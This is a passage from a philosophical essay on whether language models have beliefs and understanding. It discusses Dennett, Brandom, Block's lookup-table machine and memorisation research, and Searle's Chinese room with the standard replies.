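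A more sweeping fictionalism would cover people as well. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes Dennett's 1987 summary of an emerging consensus among interpretationists that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, although in practice we can't do without ascribing them. This view would put chatbots on the same level as people, which is not what the chatbots' critics want. Dennett himself called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon in *True Believers*.

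The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the model plays a part, such as that of a helpful assistant. Cappelen and Dever object that this makes the model's psychology richer, because playing a part requires a plan and beliefs about what the character would say. Shanahan could reply that "role-play" describes only the text, as when we say that a novel portrays a detective. But somebody had to work out the detective's deductions, just as something had to work out when the traveller's train arrives. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, but nobody without a script can reliably play a person who adds up journey times correctly unless they can do so themselves. The role-play reading therefore gives us reason to doubt that the model means what it says or cares about the traveller, but much less reason to doubt that it can do the sum.

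Frankish accepts that chatbots have a great many beliefs, but he ascribes to them only one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text from an unknown source and must reply in ways that count as cooperative by human standards. Frankish follows Dennett's method of ascribing the desires that a system ought to have given its needs, and he thinks a language model has no needs. On this view, the model believes that the traveller will arrive at 12:30, but it doesn't want her to be on time, and it has neither informed nor advised her. If Frankish is right, we can accept the beliefs in Cappelen and Dever's second premise and reject most of the goals.

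We could describe people's conversation as a chat game too. Frankish answers that people also do things other than talk, and that we need a wider range of desires to explain everything they do. By the same reasoning, we would need to attribute a wider range of desires to a language model that worked out that the traveller would be late and used a booking website to move her to an earlier train. Frankish could say that booking had become part of the game, but the more the game includes, the less playing it differs from having ordinary goals.

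### The parrot and the speaker

Robert Brandom's account of rational conversation starts from responsibility rather than prediction. According to Wanderer's *Parrots*, Brandom often introduces it by asking how a parrot that reliably says "that's red" when it sees red things differs from a person who makes the same noise in the same circumstances. The parrot may be just as accurate, but the person knows that anything red is coloured, that it isn't green all over, and that anything scarlet is red. For Brandom, someone who cannot make such inferences does not have the concept of red and has not made a claim.

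Making a claim means taking on a commitment. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, explains that if I assert that it is raining, I may not then assert that it isn't, and others may ask what entitles me to say it is raining. I might then point to the wet tiles. Brandom calls this the game of giving and asking for reasons. Each player keeps score by tracking what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say.

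A language model that handles only text is almost the opposite of the parrot. It never sees anything red, but it can explain at length what follows from something's being red. When the traveller in the train conversation moves her meeting, the model also gives up the one claim it is no longer entitled to, as a good scorekeeper would require.

One can argue from Brandom's own account that the model is answerable for what it says. It accepts challenges, gives reasons and withdraws what it can't defend. It can also keep score on the user by pointing out that she has contradicted herself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom writes that functionalism, which defines mental states by their roles in a larger system, is more promising as an account of belief than of pain or sensations of red. Functionalism doesn't exclude a machine because of what it is made of.

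Two other readers of Brandom disagree. In July 2024 Piwek asked chatbots to multiply two large numbers and then challenged their answers. Gemini always conceded, even when the user was clearly wrong, while ChatGPT-4o offered to recompute after every challenge. Piwek concluded that neither behaved like a speaker who cares how others assess what it says. These were informal tests of older models, and a model that calmly defended its correct answer would pass them. Plenty of people make assertions without caring what anyone thinks of them, and we still hold them to what they said, so insisting that such a model didn't care would not settle the matter.

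Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences of being wrong. If the model gets the sum wrong and the traveller misses her meeting, the consequences fall on her, or perhaps on the company that deployed the model, and no improvement in the model could change that. Fenoglio accepts that no behaviour could show that a system occupies such a position, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines one.

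If Fenoglio is right about what commitment requires, Brandom's account doesn't support the view that the right conduct is enough, because a person and a model could say the same things and only the person would be committed to them. But the standing that commitment requires seems a poor guide to whether a system reasons. An institution could grant a model standing without changing how the model gets from the new meeting time to the conclusion that the traveller will be on time.

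It is also unclear what would be answerable. If the commitments belong to the model, it is committed to many incompatible claims that it has made to different users. If they belong to one running instance, they last only as long as the conversation, so the instance can correct its mistake before the traveller closes the chat but not after she has missed her meeting. The model is answerable within the conversation, in that it responds to challenges as someone who had made those claims should, but no one could hold it to account later.

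### When two systems behave alike

Suppose two systems behave the same way but work quite differently inside. Cappelen and Dever can allow that one has a mind and the other doesn't. The shared behaviour is equally good evidence of a mind in each, but it would stop being good evidence for one system if somebody showed that the system lacked a feature every mind must have. On Fenoglio's reading of Brandom, neither the inner difference nor the shared behaviour matters, only each system's position among those who hold one another responsible. Davidson would also ignore the inner difference, but he thought that causal history matters, so he could treat the two systems differently if they had different pasts.

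Dennett has to say that, in the same surroundings, the two systems have the same beliefs, just as a spring-driven clock and a battery-driven clock can show the same time. He thought some version of the theory that brains contain sentence-like states corresponding to our beliefs was probably correct. But he regarded this as a separate empirical claim, which someone could doubt without doubting that people have beliefs.

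Dennett also thought that his definition put a "severe constraint" on what a believer could be like inside. A thermostat can have a simple mechanism because it does so little. Making a system recognise even ten per cent more words tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude, and a design without a compact way of representing things soon becomes too large to build. In practice, anything that behaves like a versatile believer must be sophisticated inside. But this constraint comes from limits on what can be built, which are not part of his definition of belief. If Block's lookup machine could exist and behave as a person does, Dennett would have to count it as a believer.

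## Block's lookup-table machine and the relevance of inner processing

The philosopher Ned Block described his lookup-table machine to refute the view that being intelligent is just a matter of talking sensibly. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If psychologism is true, a fully intelligent system and one with no intelligence could be alike in everything they do and would do.

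Block's psychologism allows for intelligent beings that work differently from us. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology works on quite different principles from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour is unintelligent.

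### The best behaviourist definition

Block first gave his behaviourist opponents, who define mental states in terms of behaviour, the best definition of intelligence he could find. If being intelligent means passing Turing's test, one lucky pass makes a machine intelligent. A behaviourist can avoid this by defining intelligence as a disposition to pass, meaning that the machine tends to pass whenever it is tested. But this definition still relies on judges, who may fail an intelligent machine because its odd style gives it away, or pass a simple program like ELIZA. Block therefore dropped the judges and asked only that the replies be sensible. He allowed, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists could define "sensible" without mentioning minds.

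The word "disposition" was also a problem, because an intelligent person who is determined to seem stupid, or who is paralysed, has no disposition to reply sensibly. Such a person still has the capacity, since they would reply sensibly if they wanted to or if their muscles worked. Block's final version therefore defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

This definition escapes the usual objections to behaviourism. An actor can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block meant his machine to be a counterexample that imitates intelligence perfectly without being intelligent.

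### A reply for every possible conversation

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagined a large team of programmers who write a sensible reply to every opening remark a judge could type, including gibberish. They then write a reply to everything the judge could type next, and so on until they have covered an hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores these conversations as a tree, finds each remark the judge types and prints the reply stored beneath it.

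Such a machine would answer all the traveller's questions about her train correctly. Whether she writes that her meeting has moved to 12:45, to 12:20 or to another room, her message has its own branch with the right reply already stored, so the machine never adds 2 hours 50 minutes to 9:40. Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

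The computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already made a shorter version of the argument in 1956, which Shieber (2006) quotes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* They observed that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition without doing what we ordinarily call thinking. Block goes further mainly by working out the definition he attacks. His argument has three premises and two conclusions.

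1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, then anything that could have this capacity would be intelligent.
2. A machine could have this capacity, for a conversation of any fixed length, by looking up stored replies.
3. That machine would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore, intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.
5. What the machine lacks is the right kind of processing, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

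The first premise only spells out what a definition is. The others are all open to challenge, and so is the step from 4 to 5.

### Too big to build

Nobody could build this machine. Block used an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

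The numbers are just as bad when we count in tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings of 1,000 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

Nearly all of these are nonsense. But even with only two sensible choices at each token, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, conversations of that length, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The tree is smaller because it stores just one reply to each remark, so only the judge's choices multiply. If the judge types half the tokens, that leaves 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, conversations.

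Block replied that the machine need only be logically possible. A definition of intelligence is a claim about what the concept covers, so a counterexample can refute it even if the laws of physics rule that case out. In a later essay, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, he argues that if passing the test were what we meant by intelligence, an unintelligent machine that passed would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and could not exist in any universe, whatever its physics.

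Block's machine is a good reply to anyone who offers a definition of thinking. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) reports the answer of the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, which is that Turing didn't offer one. On their reading, he claimed only that machines that do well in the imitation game do in fact think, and Block's machine is not a counterexample to that claim because it cannot exist.

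Block also suggested that a smaller machine might be physically possible if the test allowed only Basic English, which has 850 words. This helps very little, because by the time the judge has typed 28 words there are more than 10⁸⁰ possible strings, and the machine must have a reply to each. His better suggestion was to combine a modest number of stored conversations with some of ELIZA's tricks and aim only to do as well as ordinary, easily bored people. That machine might well fool many judges, but it would not refute the definition, because it would lack the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever a judge typed.

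Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper in 1978. According to Block, he wanted to count a system as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each further step of the task multiplies the resources required. Dennett could then deny that the lookup machine thinks. Block answered that Dennett would also be conceding psychologism, because how a system's resources grow is a fact about its processing. That seems right, although Dennett would be conceding much less than if he required a particular mechanism.

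### What a test can show in a finite universe

Shieber accepts Block's argument as a point of logic but denies that it makes conversation poor evidence of intelligence. Each extra bit of conversation length doubles the number of conversations a table has to cover, so a table with N bits of storage can only cover conversations of about log₂ N bits. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. Shieber generously raises this to 10²⁰⁰, which gives a limit of about 670 bits. English carries about five bits per word, so a table the size of the universe could cover less than 140 words of conversation, or under a minute of speech.

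*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates the limit more carefully and puts it at about 37 seconds. The limit falls to 27 seconds if signals cannot travel through the store faster than light. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

A test samples only a few conversations, so Shieber also needed a way to infer a general capacity from the sample. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, its chance of handling three quarters of a random 1,000 would be about 1 in 10²⁷. He concludes that a system that keeps passing tests of a minute or more almost certainly isn't relying on a lookup table.

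The weak point in Shieber's calculation is the word "random", because real judges are predictable. Most of those in Jones and Bergen's games made small talk, much of which a modest stock of prepared replies can handle. ELIZA convinced almost a quarter of the judges without anything like a complete table. The calculation therefore works best for judges who try to ask things nobody would have prepared for. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether another argument could show that passing isn't enough.

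In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the table against a different view, that no program could ever pass the test. The table is a program that would pass, so the sceptic can argue only that any program that passes must use resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Language models are evidence against that claim. A model's weights take up the same space however long the conversation lasts, and GPT-5 still passed for human in most of Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games.

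### Where the replies came from

Block rejected the objection that every machine gets its intelligence from its programmers. He argued that programmers could build a machine that learns and solves problems for itself, and that its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

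Block compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by playing each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is clever, because he only repeats his opponents' moves.

Although these examples suggest that the machine's history disqualifies it, Block's considered view is that its processing is too elementary for it to be intelligent. He says in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. The programmers' role only explains how something so simple could look intelligent.

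McDermott, a computer scientist, imagines a different origin for the table. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by replacing calculations with stored results, and in principle an automatic procedure could keep doing this until only a table was left. Nobody would have thought of the table's replies in advance. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, we should grant them to the table too, since it is an optimised version of the same program. He thinks we overlook this because we focus on the trivial lookup program and ignore the table as a whole.

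This is a good reason not to say that the intelligence must belong to the programmers, but a weaker reason to credit the table with any. A printed table of square roots gives the same answers as the procedure that produced it, but no calculation happens when we look one up. Optimising a program preserves its replies, but whether it also preserves thinking depends on whether thinking consists in the replies or in how the program produces them, which is what Block and the behaviourists disagree about. McDermott could say that the thinking took place while the procedure was filling in the table, but then the finished machine would only be retrieving the results.

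### Is it the behaviour after all?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine is unintelligent but rejects Block's explanation. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing, and that the example therefore supports a form of behaviourism. He adopts Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

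A behaviourist who denies that the machine is intelligent has to find something wrong with its behaviour. One candidate is that the machine stops when its hour is up. Block pointed out that people also stop, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A behaviourist might answer that a person with unlimited memory and patience could go on, whereas the machine would need new replies. But Block argued that a strict behaviourist can't separate a person's memory and motivation from whatever produces the replies, as this comparison requires.

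Judges might also detect the machine by its repetitions. If it stores only one reply to each remark, two judges who type the same things will receive the same answers, and they would notice if they compared transcripts. McDermott therefore says that Block's argument needs judges who don't compare them. Repetition is suspicious, but it isn't what makes the machine unintelligent. Block's other version stores many sensible replies and chooses among them at random, which makes it less repetitive but no more intelligent.

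Ben-Yami has a stronger case if we consider everything people do with language, such as remarking on the rain outside or asking for the salt and then using it. A typed conversation leaves out these connections between words and surroundings. Block tried to include them by imagining a robot with a stored response to every possible sequence of sensory inputs. The number of sequences would again be finite if the robot's senses registered limited detail. If such a robot is possible in principle, it would behave just like a person in every situation, so Ben-Yami could not point to a fault in its behaviour to deny that it thinks. Ben-Yami would have to accept either that it thinks or that what happens inside it matters to whether it does.

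### Whether language models are lookup tables

Like Block's machine, language models talk sensibly because of things that people wrote earlier. If they merely found the right passage and printed it, Block's verdict would apply to them. Philosophers often call his machine Blockhead, and Millière and Buckner deny that language models are literally Blockheads. They accept that models memorise some text word for word, but cite evidence that this memorisation is limited and that models also write text that was not in their training data.

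*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studied the text memorised by Pythia, a family of models with public training data and between 70 million and 12 billion weights. A passage counted as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Most of the memorised passages had occurred at least six times in the training data, as software licences and Bible verses tend to. Others were sequences that repeat or count upwards, which a model could continue correctly without having seen them, so an exact copy doesn't always come from storage. The remainder, rarer passages with no such pattern, rose from 4.49% of the memorised text in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest, so larger models do store more unusual text.

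*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences of tokens. These contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added more sequences, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using other methods, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8.

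Even the highest of these figures is far below what a table would need. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth as much. Compressing the text would narrow the gap but not close it, and the training text is a tiny fraction of what Blockhead would have to store. By Shieber's reasoning, a complete table of 3.6 gigabytes would cover conversations of about seven words, and one as large as the capacity of a trillion-parameter model would cover about eight.

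Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text with duplicates removed. Once there was more text than a model could store, the model began to do better on passages it had never seen. With enough training text, its completions were exact no more often for passages from its training data than for new ones. In those experiments, therefore, its exact completions came from general patterns it had learned rather than memory of particular passages.

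In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked directly for new wording in models' answers. They asked models to finish stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with household objects, then searched the training data for every short sequence of words in the answers. The table gives the results for five-word sequences from OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small model with post-training, and from people given the same tasks, along with the average quality of the answers, as rated from 0 to 1 by GPT-4o.

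| Task and writer | Five-word sequences absent from the training data | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry, model | 71% | 0.62 |
| Poetry, people | 36% | 0.63 |
| Practical problems, model | 56% | 0.62 |
| Practical problems, people | 60% | 0.91 |

New wording alone is poor evidence of thought, since random typing would score close to 100% on novelty, so the quality ratings matter too. The model's poetry was newer in wording than the human lines and about as good, but its solutions to practical problems were much worse than people's. Models without post-training did worse than people overall on all three tasks. A model could also produce new five-word sequences by joining familiar phrases or rewording a familiar idea. The result rules out a machine that prints whole stored replies, but the model could still depend heavily on its training text.

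A system without enough room to store a table of answers must produce them another way, sometimes by following a procedure. A table of arrival times for every departure minute and every train journey of up to a day, measured in whole minutes, would need more than two million entries, whereas the rules for adding hours and minutes take only a few lines. But a pocket calculator also follows rules for addition, and nobody thinks it understands train timetables. Block's reason for calling the lookup machine unintelligent doesn't apply to language models, but this alone doesn't show that they are intelligent.

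Block did not specify what kind of processing would be enough for intelligence. He said his machine lacked the necessary "richness" of processing, suggested that this richness might involve general principles of learning and problem solving, and wished he could say more. He even doubted that a computer would be intelligent if it worked out your replies by simulating your brain cell by cell, though Shieber reports that Block later thought this went too far. The philosopher John Searle argued that no program, however rich its processing, is enough for understanding.

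## Searle's Chinese room and the replies to it

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined doing a computer's job himself to test whether running the right program could be enough for understanding. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book, which tells him which characters to hand out in response to which others. The rules identify the characters only by shape. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, but he doesn't know that the characters are a story and questions. He follows the rules and hands back characters that answer the questions as well as a native speaker would.

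Searle took his example from a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about restaurant stories. If a customer's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, readers conclude that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored general information about restaurants. The man in the room could also give that answer, without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger. If people also gave him stories in English, his answers in the two languages would look equally good to an outsider, but he would understand only the English ones.

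The conversation about the train could take place in this room too. The traveller writes in Chinese that her meeting has moved to 12:45, and the man follows his rules and hands out characters telling her she will be on time, without knowing that anyone is travelling. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would understand nothing either, because it has nothing that the man lacks. He was arguing against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. He did not object to using programs as tools for studying the mind.

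### The argument behind the story

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, turned the story into an argument with three premises.

1. Computer programs are formal: they consist of rules for manipulating symbols, and the rules make no reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Formal structure by itself neither constitutes content nor suffices for it.
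4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

Searle uses the room to support the third premise. If his argument is sound and a language model has nothing relevant besides its program, the model's symbols have no content. It would then have no premises about trains or meetings, so when it withdraws the claim that the traveller will be late, it would not be drawing a conclusion about her journey. The model would therefore be arational as well as lacking understanding, however sensible its replies.

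Searle concluded that nothing can think just because it runs a certain program. He did not deny that machines can think. He thought that brains are machines, and even that they are digital computers in the weak sense that some program describes what they do. He also left open whether someone could build a thinking machine from silicon.

Searle's argument rules out many more programs than Block's. Block thought the lookup machine unintelligent because its processing was too simple, so a program with richer processing could still be intelligent. Searle argued that no formal principles are enough for understanding, because a person could follow any of them without understanding. On his view, replacing the lookup table with a program that adds journey times would make no difference. Block disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists him among the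 first to defend the systems reply.

### The man who memorises the rule book

According to the systems reply, it doesn't matter that the man understands no Chinese, because he is only one part of what produces the answers, like the processor in a computer. Proponents say that the man, the rule book, the stored characters and the scratch paper together form a system that does understand Chinese. They therefore deny that the room establishes the third premise.

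Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

This answer relies on the unstated principle that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland rejected that principle in 2002, pointing out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. The example shows that we can't infer what the parts of a person can do from what the person can do, though one may doubt that a part of the brain *understands* an equation.

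The philosopher David Cole argued that any understanding in the Chinese room would belong to distinct minds that the running program creates, not to the man or the room. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. Cole considered personal questions put to the room. If someone asks it in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not give the man's height or his breakfast. If the rules also produce answers in Korean, those answers could express different memories and deny any knowledge of Chinese.

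If Cole is right, the man in the room would say he understood no Chinese whether or not the program had created something that did understand it. Since his report is equally likely in both cases, Bayes's rule implies that it shouldn't change how probable we think it is that the program created such a thing. His ignorance would be good evidence that nothing there understood Chinese only if we already knew that he was the one who would have to understand it.

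Searle found it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man could not. He also accused his critics of begging the question, since their only reason for saying the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He added that a stomach can also be described as processing information, so the same reasoning would imply that stomachs understand.

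The accusation would be fair against anyone who used the systems reply to prove that the room understands. But Searle was offering a proof, and his critics need only show a gap in it. The stomach is a poor comparison because it cannot answer a question in Chinese about whether the customer ate his hamburger. Searle replied that the characters carry no more information for the man than food does, but that again concerns only what the man knows.

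### Chess moves and borrowed meaning

In the 1990 article, Searle gave another argument for the third premise, one that doesn't depend on the man's ignorance. He imagined the man treating the Chinese characters as moves in a chess game, while a woman watching through the window interprets them as stock market predictions. Searle concluded that the system has no meanings of its own, because formal symbols can be interpreted in any number of ways.

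Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something. On Searle's view, a thought has original intentionality, so your belief that it is raining is about the rain whether or not anybody interprets it. Written words and the outputs of computers have only derived intentionality, which they get from the people who write, program or read them. When an adding machine prints "4", the mark stands for a number because people interpret it that way. Dennett rejected the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that all intentionality is derived, including our own.

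The chess interpretation is harder to maintain than Searle suggests, because it has to turn every answer into a legal move, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. A scheme invented to fit the first ten answers would probably fail on the eleventh, whereas the Chinese interpretation would keep working. Block and others made a similar objection when Searle later claimed that even a wall runs a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program. A computer would have gone through different states, as specified by the program, if its input had been different, and this isn't true of the wall.

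Still, more than one interpretation may pass this test. Someone who systematically swapped "left" and "right" might make just as much sense of all of the room's output, since a text can be consistent under both readings. So the pattern of symbols may not determine what they mean, and we may have to look outside the room to find out.

### Robots and simulated brains

The robot reply appeals to connections between the computer and the world outside it. If the computer were in a robot that had a television camera, moved around, hammered nails and ate, its symbol for a hamburger might be about hamburgers because of its connections with real ones. Those who give this reply can accept all three premises, and even the conclusion that a program *by itself* is not enough. They deny only that a computer with the right connections to the world must still lack content.

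Searle pointed out that the robot reply already concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then put the man inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols. The same answer applies to current chatbots that accept photographs, because a photograph reaches the network as another set of numbers.

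The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that Searle had shown only that having a little man in the middle is the wrong kind of connection, not that every kind would fail. Another problem with Searle's answer is that if a symbol gets its content from its links with hamburgers, the man doesn't need to know about those links, just as a photograph can be of Turing even if nobody recognises him. Searle's assumption that the content would have to be available to the man fits his view that meaning is subjective, but defenders of the robot reply don't share that view.

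The brain-simulator reply instead changes the program to one that reproduces every nerve cell firing in a native Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions. If the program misses nothing in how her brain processes the story, it seems arbitrary to say that she understands and the machine doesn't. This reply directly attacks the third premise, since what the machine shares with her brain is its formal structure.

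Searle answered by replacing the computer with a man operating water pipes. The man looks up in his rule book which valves to open, each connection between pipes corresponds to a connection between nerve cells, and the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the two together don't either. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and Searle argued that a simulated brain likewise copies the pattern of nerve firings without the brain's power to produce understanding.

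But simulating some things does produce the real thing. A computer that simulates a person adding 2 hours 50 minutes to 9:40 gets a real arrival time, which a traveller can rely on. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, so the rainstorm example can't settle it. Searle's water-pipe example also relies on our feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, whereas in the original story he could say from his own case that he would not understand Chinese.

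A better test of that feeling is to change a brain gradually. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the old cells did. You would go on talking as before, but Pylyshyn suggested that on Searle's view you would at some point stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say when that could happen, or why you would never mention it. Searle could reply that the chips have the relevant powers of nerve cells, but he would then need to explain why chips can have those powers when pipes can't.

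### How do you know that anyone understands?

Supporters of the other-minds reply ask what entitles us to say that a fluent machine understands nothing, since we judge other people by their behaviour too. They don't challenge any of the three premises. Turing made much the same point when he wrote of the polite convention that everyone thinks. Rapaport cites Searle's argument as the case for saying that language models could pass Turing's test without being intelligent, but he observes that we don't decide whether people are intelligent by checking how their neurons fire.

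Searle answered this reply in only a few sentences. He said the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. What he attributes can't be just a program and its output, because the room has those without understanding.

This separates the constitutive question from the evidential one, and Searle was right to insist on the difference. He granted that if we met a robot that behaved like a person and knew nothing more about it, we would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind. He thought we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. This discovery would be like learning, in Cappelen and Dever's example, that the man holding a knife over a corpse was a surgeon. But learning about the program weakens the evidence from behaviour only if programs exclude understanding. If the Chinese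 room doesn't show that they do, the behaviour remains as good evidence as it was before.

### What we can tell from a very slow room

All of Searle's answers depend on our confidence that nothing in the room understands. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree with him about the room but deny that it supports the third premise. They imagine someone in the 1860s objecting to James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The objector waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to the theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the objector concludes that electric and magnetic forces could never be enough for light.

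The objector is wrong because the magnet moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce visible waves. Churchland and Churchland argue that Searle's third premise resembles the objector's claim about forces. In their view, it seems obvious only because we know so little about how meaning arises, and it already contains most of the conclusion it is supposed to support.

Searle replied that the two cases differ. Further research could discover more of the physical effects of electromagnetic waves, but the symbols 0 and 1 are abstractions and have no physical effects. A computer does give off heat and hum, but defenders of strong AI can't appeal to these effects because they hold that the hardware doesn't matter.

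The philosopher David Chalmers answered with a parody in 1996. In the parody, recipes are formal, and formal structure isn't enough to make anything crumbly. Cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse a recipe with the physical process of following it, and running a program is a physical process too. This is a serious objection to the step from Searle's premises to any claim about running computers. But it doesn't answer his worry about materials, because following a recipe makes a cake only with the right ingredients. Sand won't work in place of flour, and Searle thought that pipes and silicon might likewise be the wrong materials for a mind.

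The speed and size of the room still affect how far we should trust our reaction to it. A language model with 8 billion weights, which is small by present standards, performs roughly one multiplication per weight to produce one token. A man who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would need about 250 years for a single token, and several thousand for the sentence telling the traveller she will be on time. If he had memorised the rules, he would have 8 billion numbers in his head. We have no experience of anyone like this, so we have little basis for being sure what could or couldn't be going on in him.

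Dennett went further and argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what matters in time to act on it is not intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed, arguing that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right that slowness gives us no reason to think the room fails to understand. Its slowness should still make us distrust our confidence that it fails.

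### A rule book that nobody wrote

Searle first aimed his argument at a program that answered questions about restaurant stories by following rules its programmers had written. Nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows to answer such questions, since training set its weights. Churchland and Churchland thought that neural networks, the kind of system a language model is, escape the argument. They said that a neural network turns one pattern of activity into another, and that manipulating symbols by rules is at most a skill it may learn.

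Searle replied with the Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English and carry out the operations of the units and connections in a network. With the right adjustments, they produce correct answers in Chinese, though none of them understands a word of it. He added that any calculation that many units can do at once can also be done step by step, so the man in the original room could do all the work of the gym alone.

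Searle's gym does little to strengthen his case. Churchland and Churchland point out that no single neuron understands English either, although a whole brain does. They also calculate that a gym with one person for each neuron and one for each connection between neurons would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population. If the gym did reproduce the workings of a brain, they say, we should expect it to think, though slowly.

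But Searle was right that training doesn't exempt a network from his argument. Language models run on digital computers, and their software is as formal as Schank's program. It contains instructions to multiply and add numbers without reference to what the numbers stand for, and a man with enough time could follow them by hand. If the third premise is true, it applies to language models as much as to the systems Searle knew.

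The man in Searle's original room handles Chinese characters throughout, so it is natural to look to him for any understanding of them. If he instead works out a trained language model's replies, he sees characters only at the beginning and the end and does arithmetic in between. His ignorance of Chinese is then even less informative about whether the process as a whole involves any understanding.

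Training also makes it less clear where the model's meaning would be borrowed from. Searle said that the apparent intentionality of computers is in the minds of the people who program and use them. Schank's group knew what the symbols in its program were supposed to stand for, but the engineers who train a language model don't assign meanings to its individual weights. Searle could say that the model's words borrow their meaning from the people who wrote the training text and those who read the replies. This is plausible for the words, but less so for the states inside the network, which nobody was interpreting when training produced them. If those states have any content, it did not come from someone deciding what they should mean.

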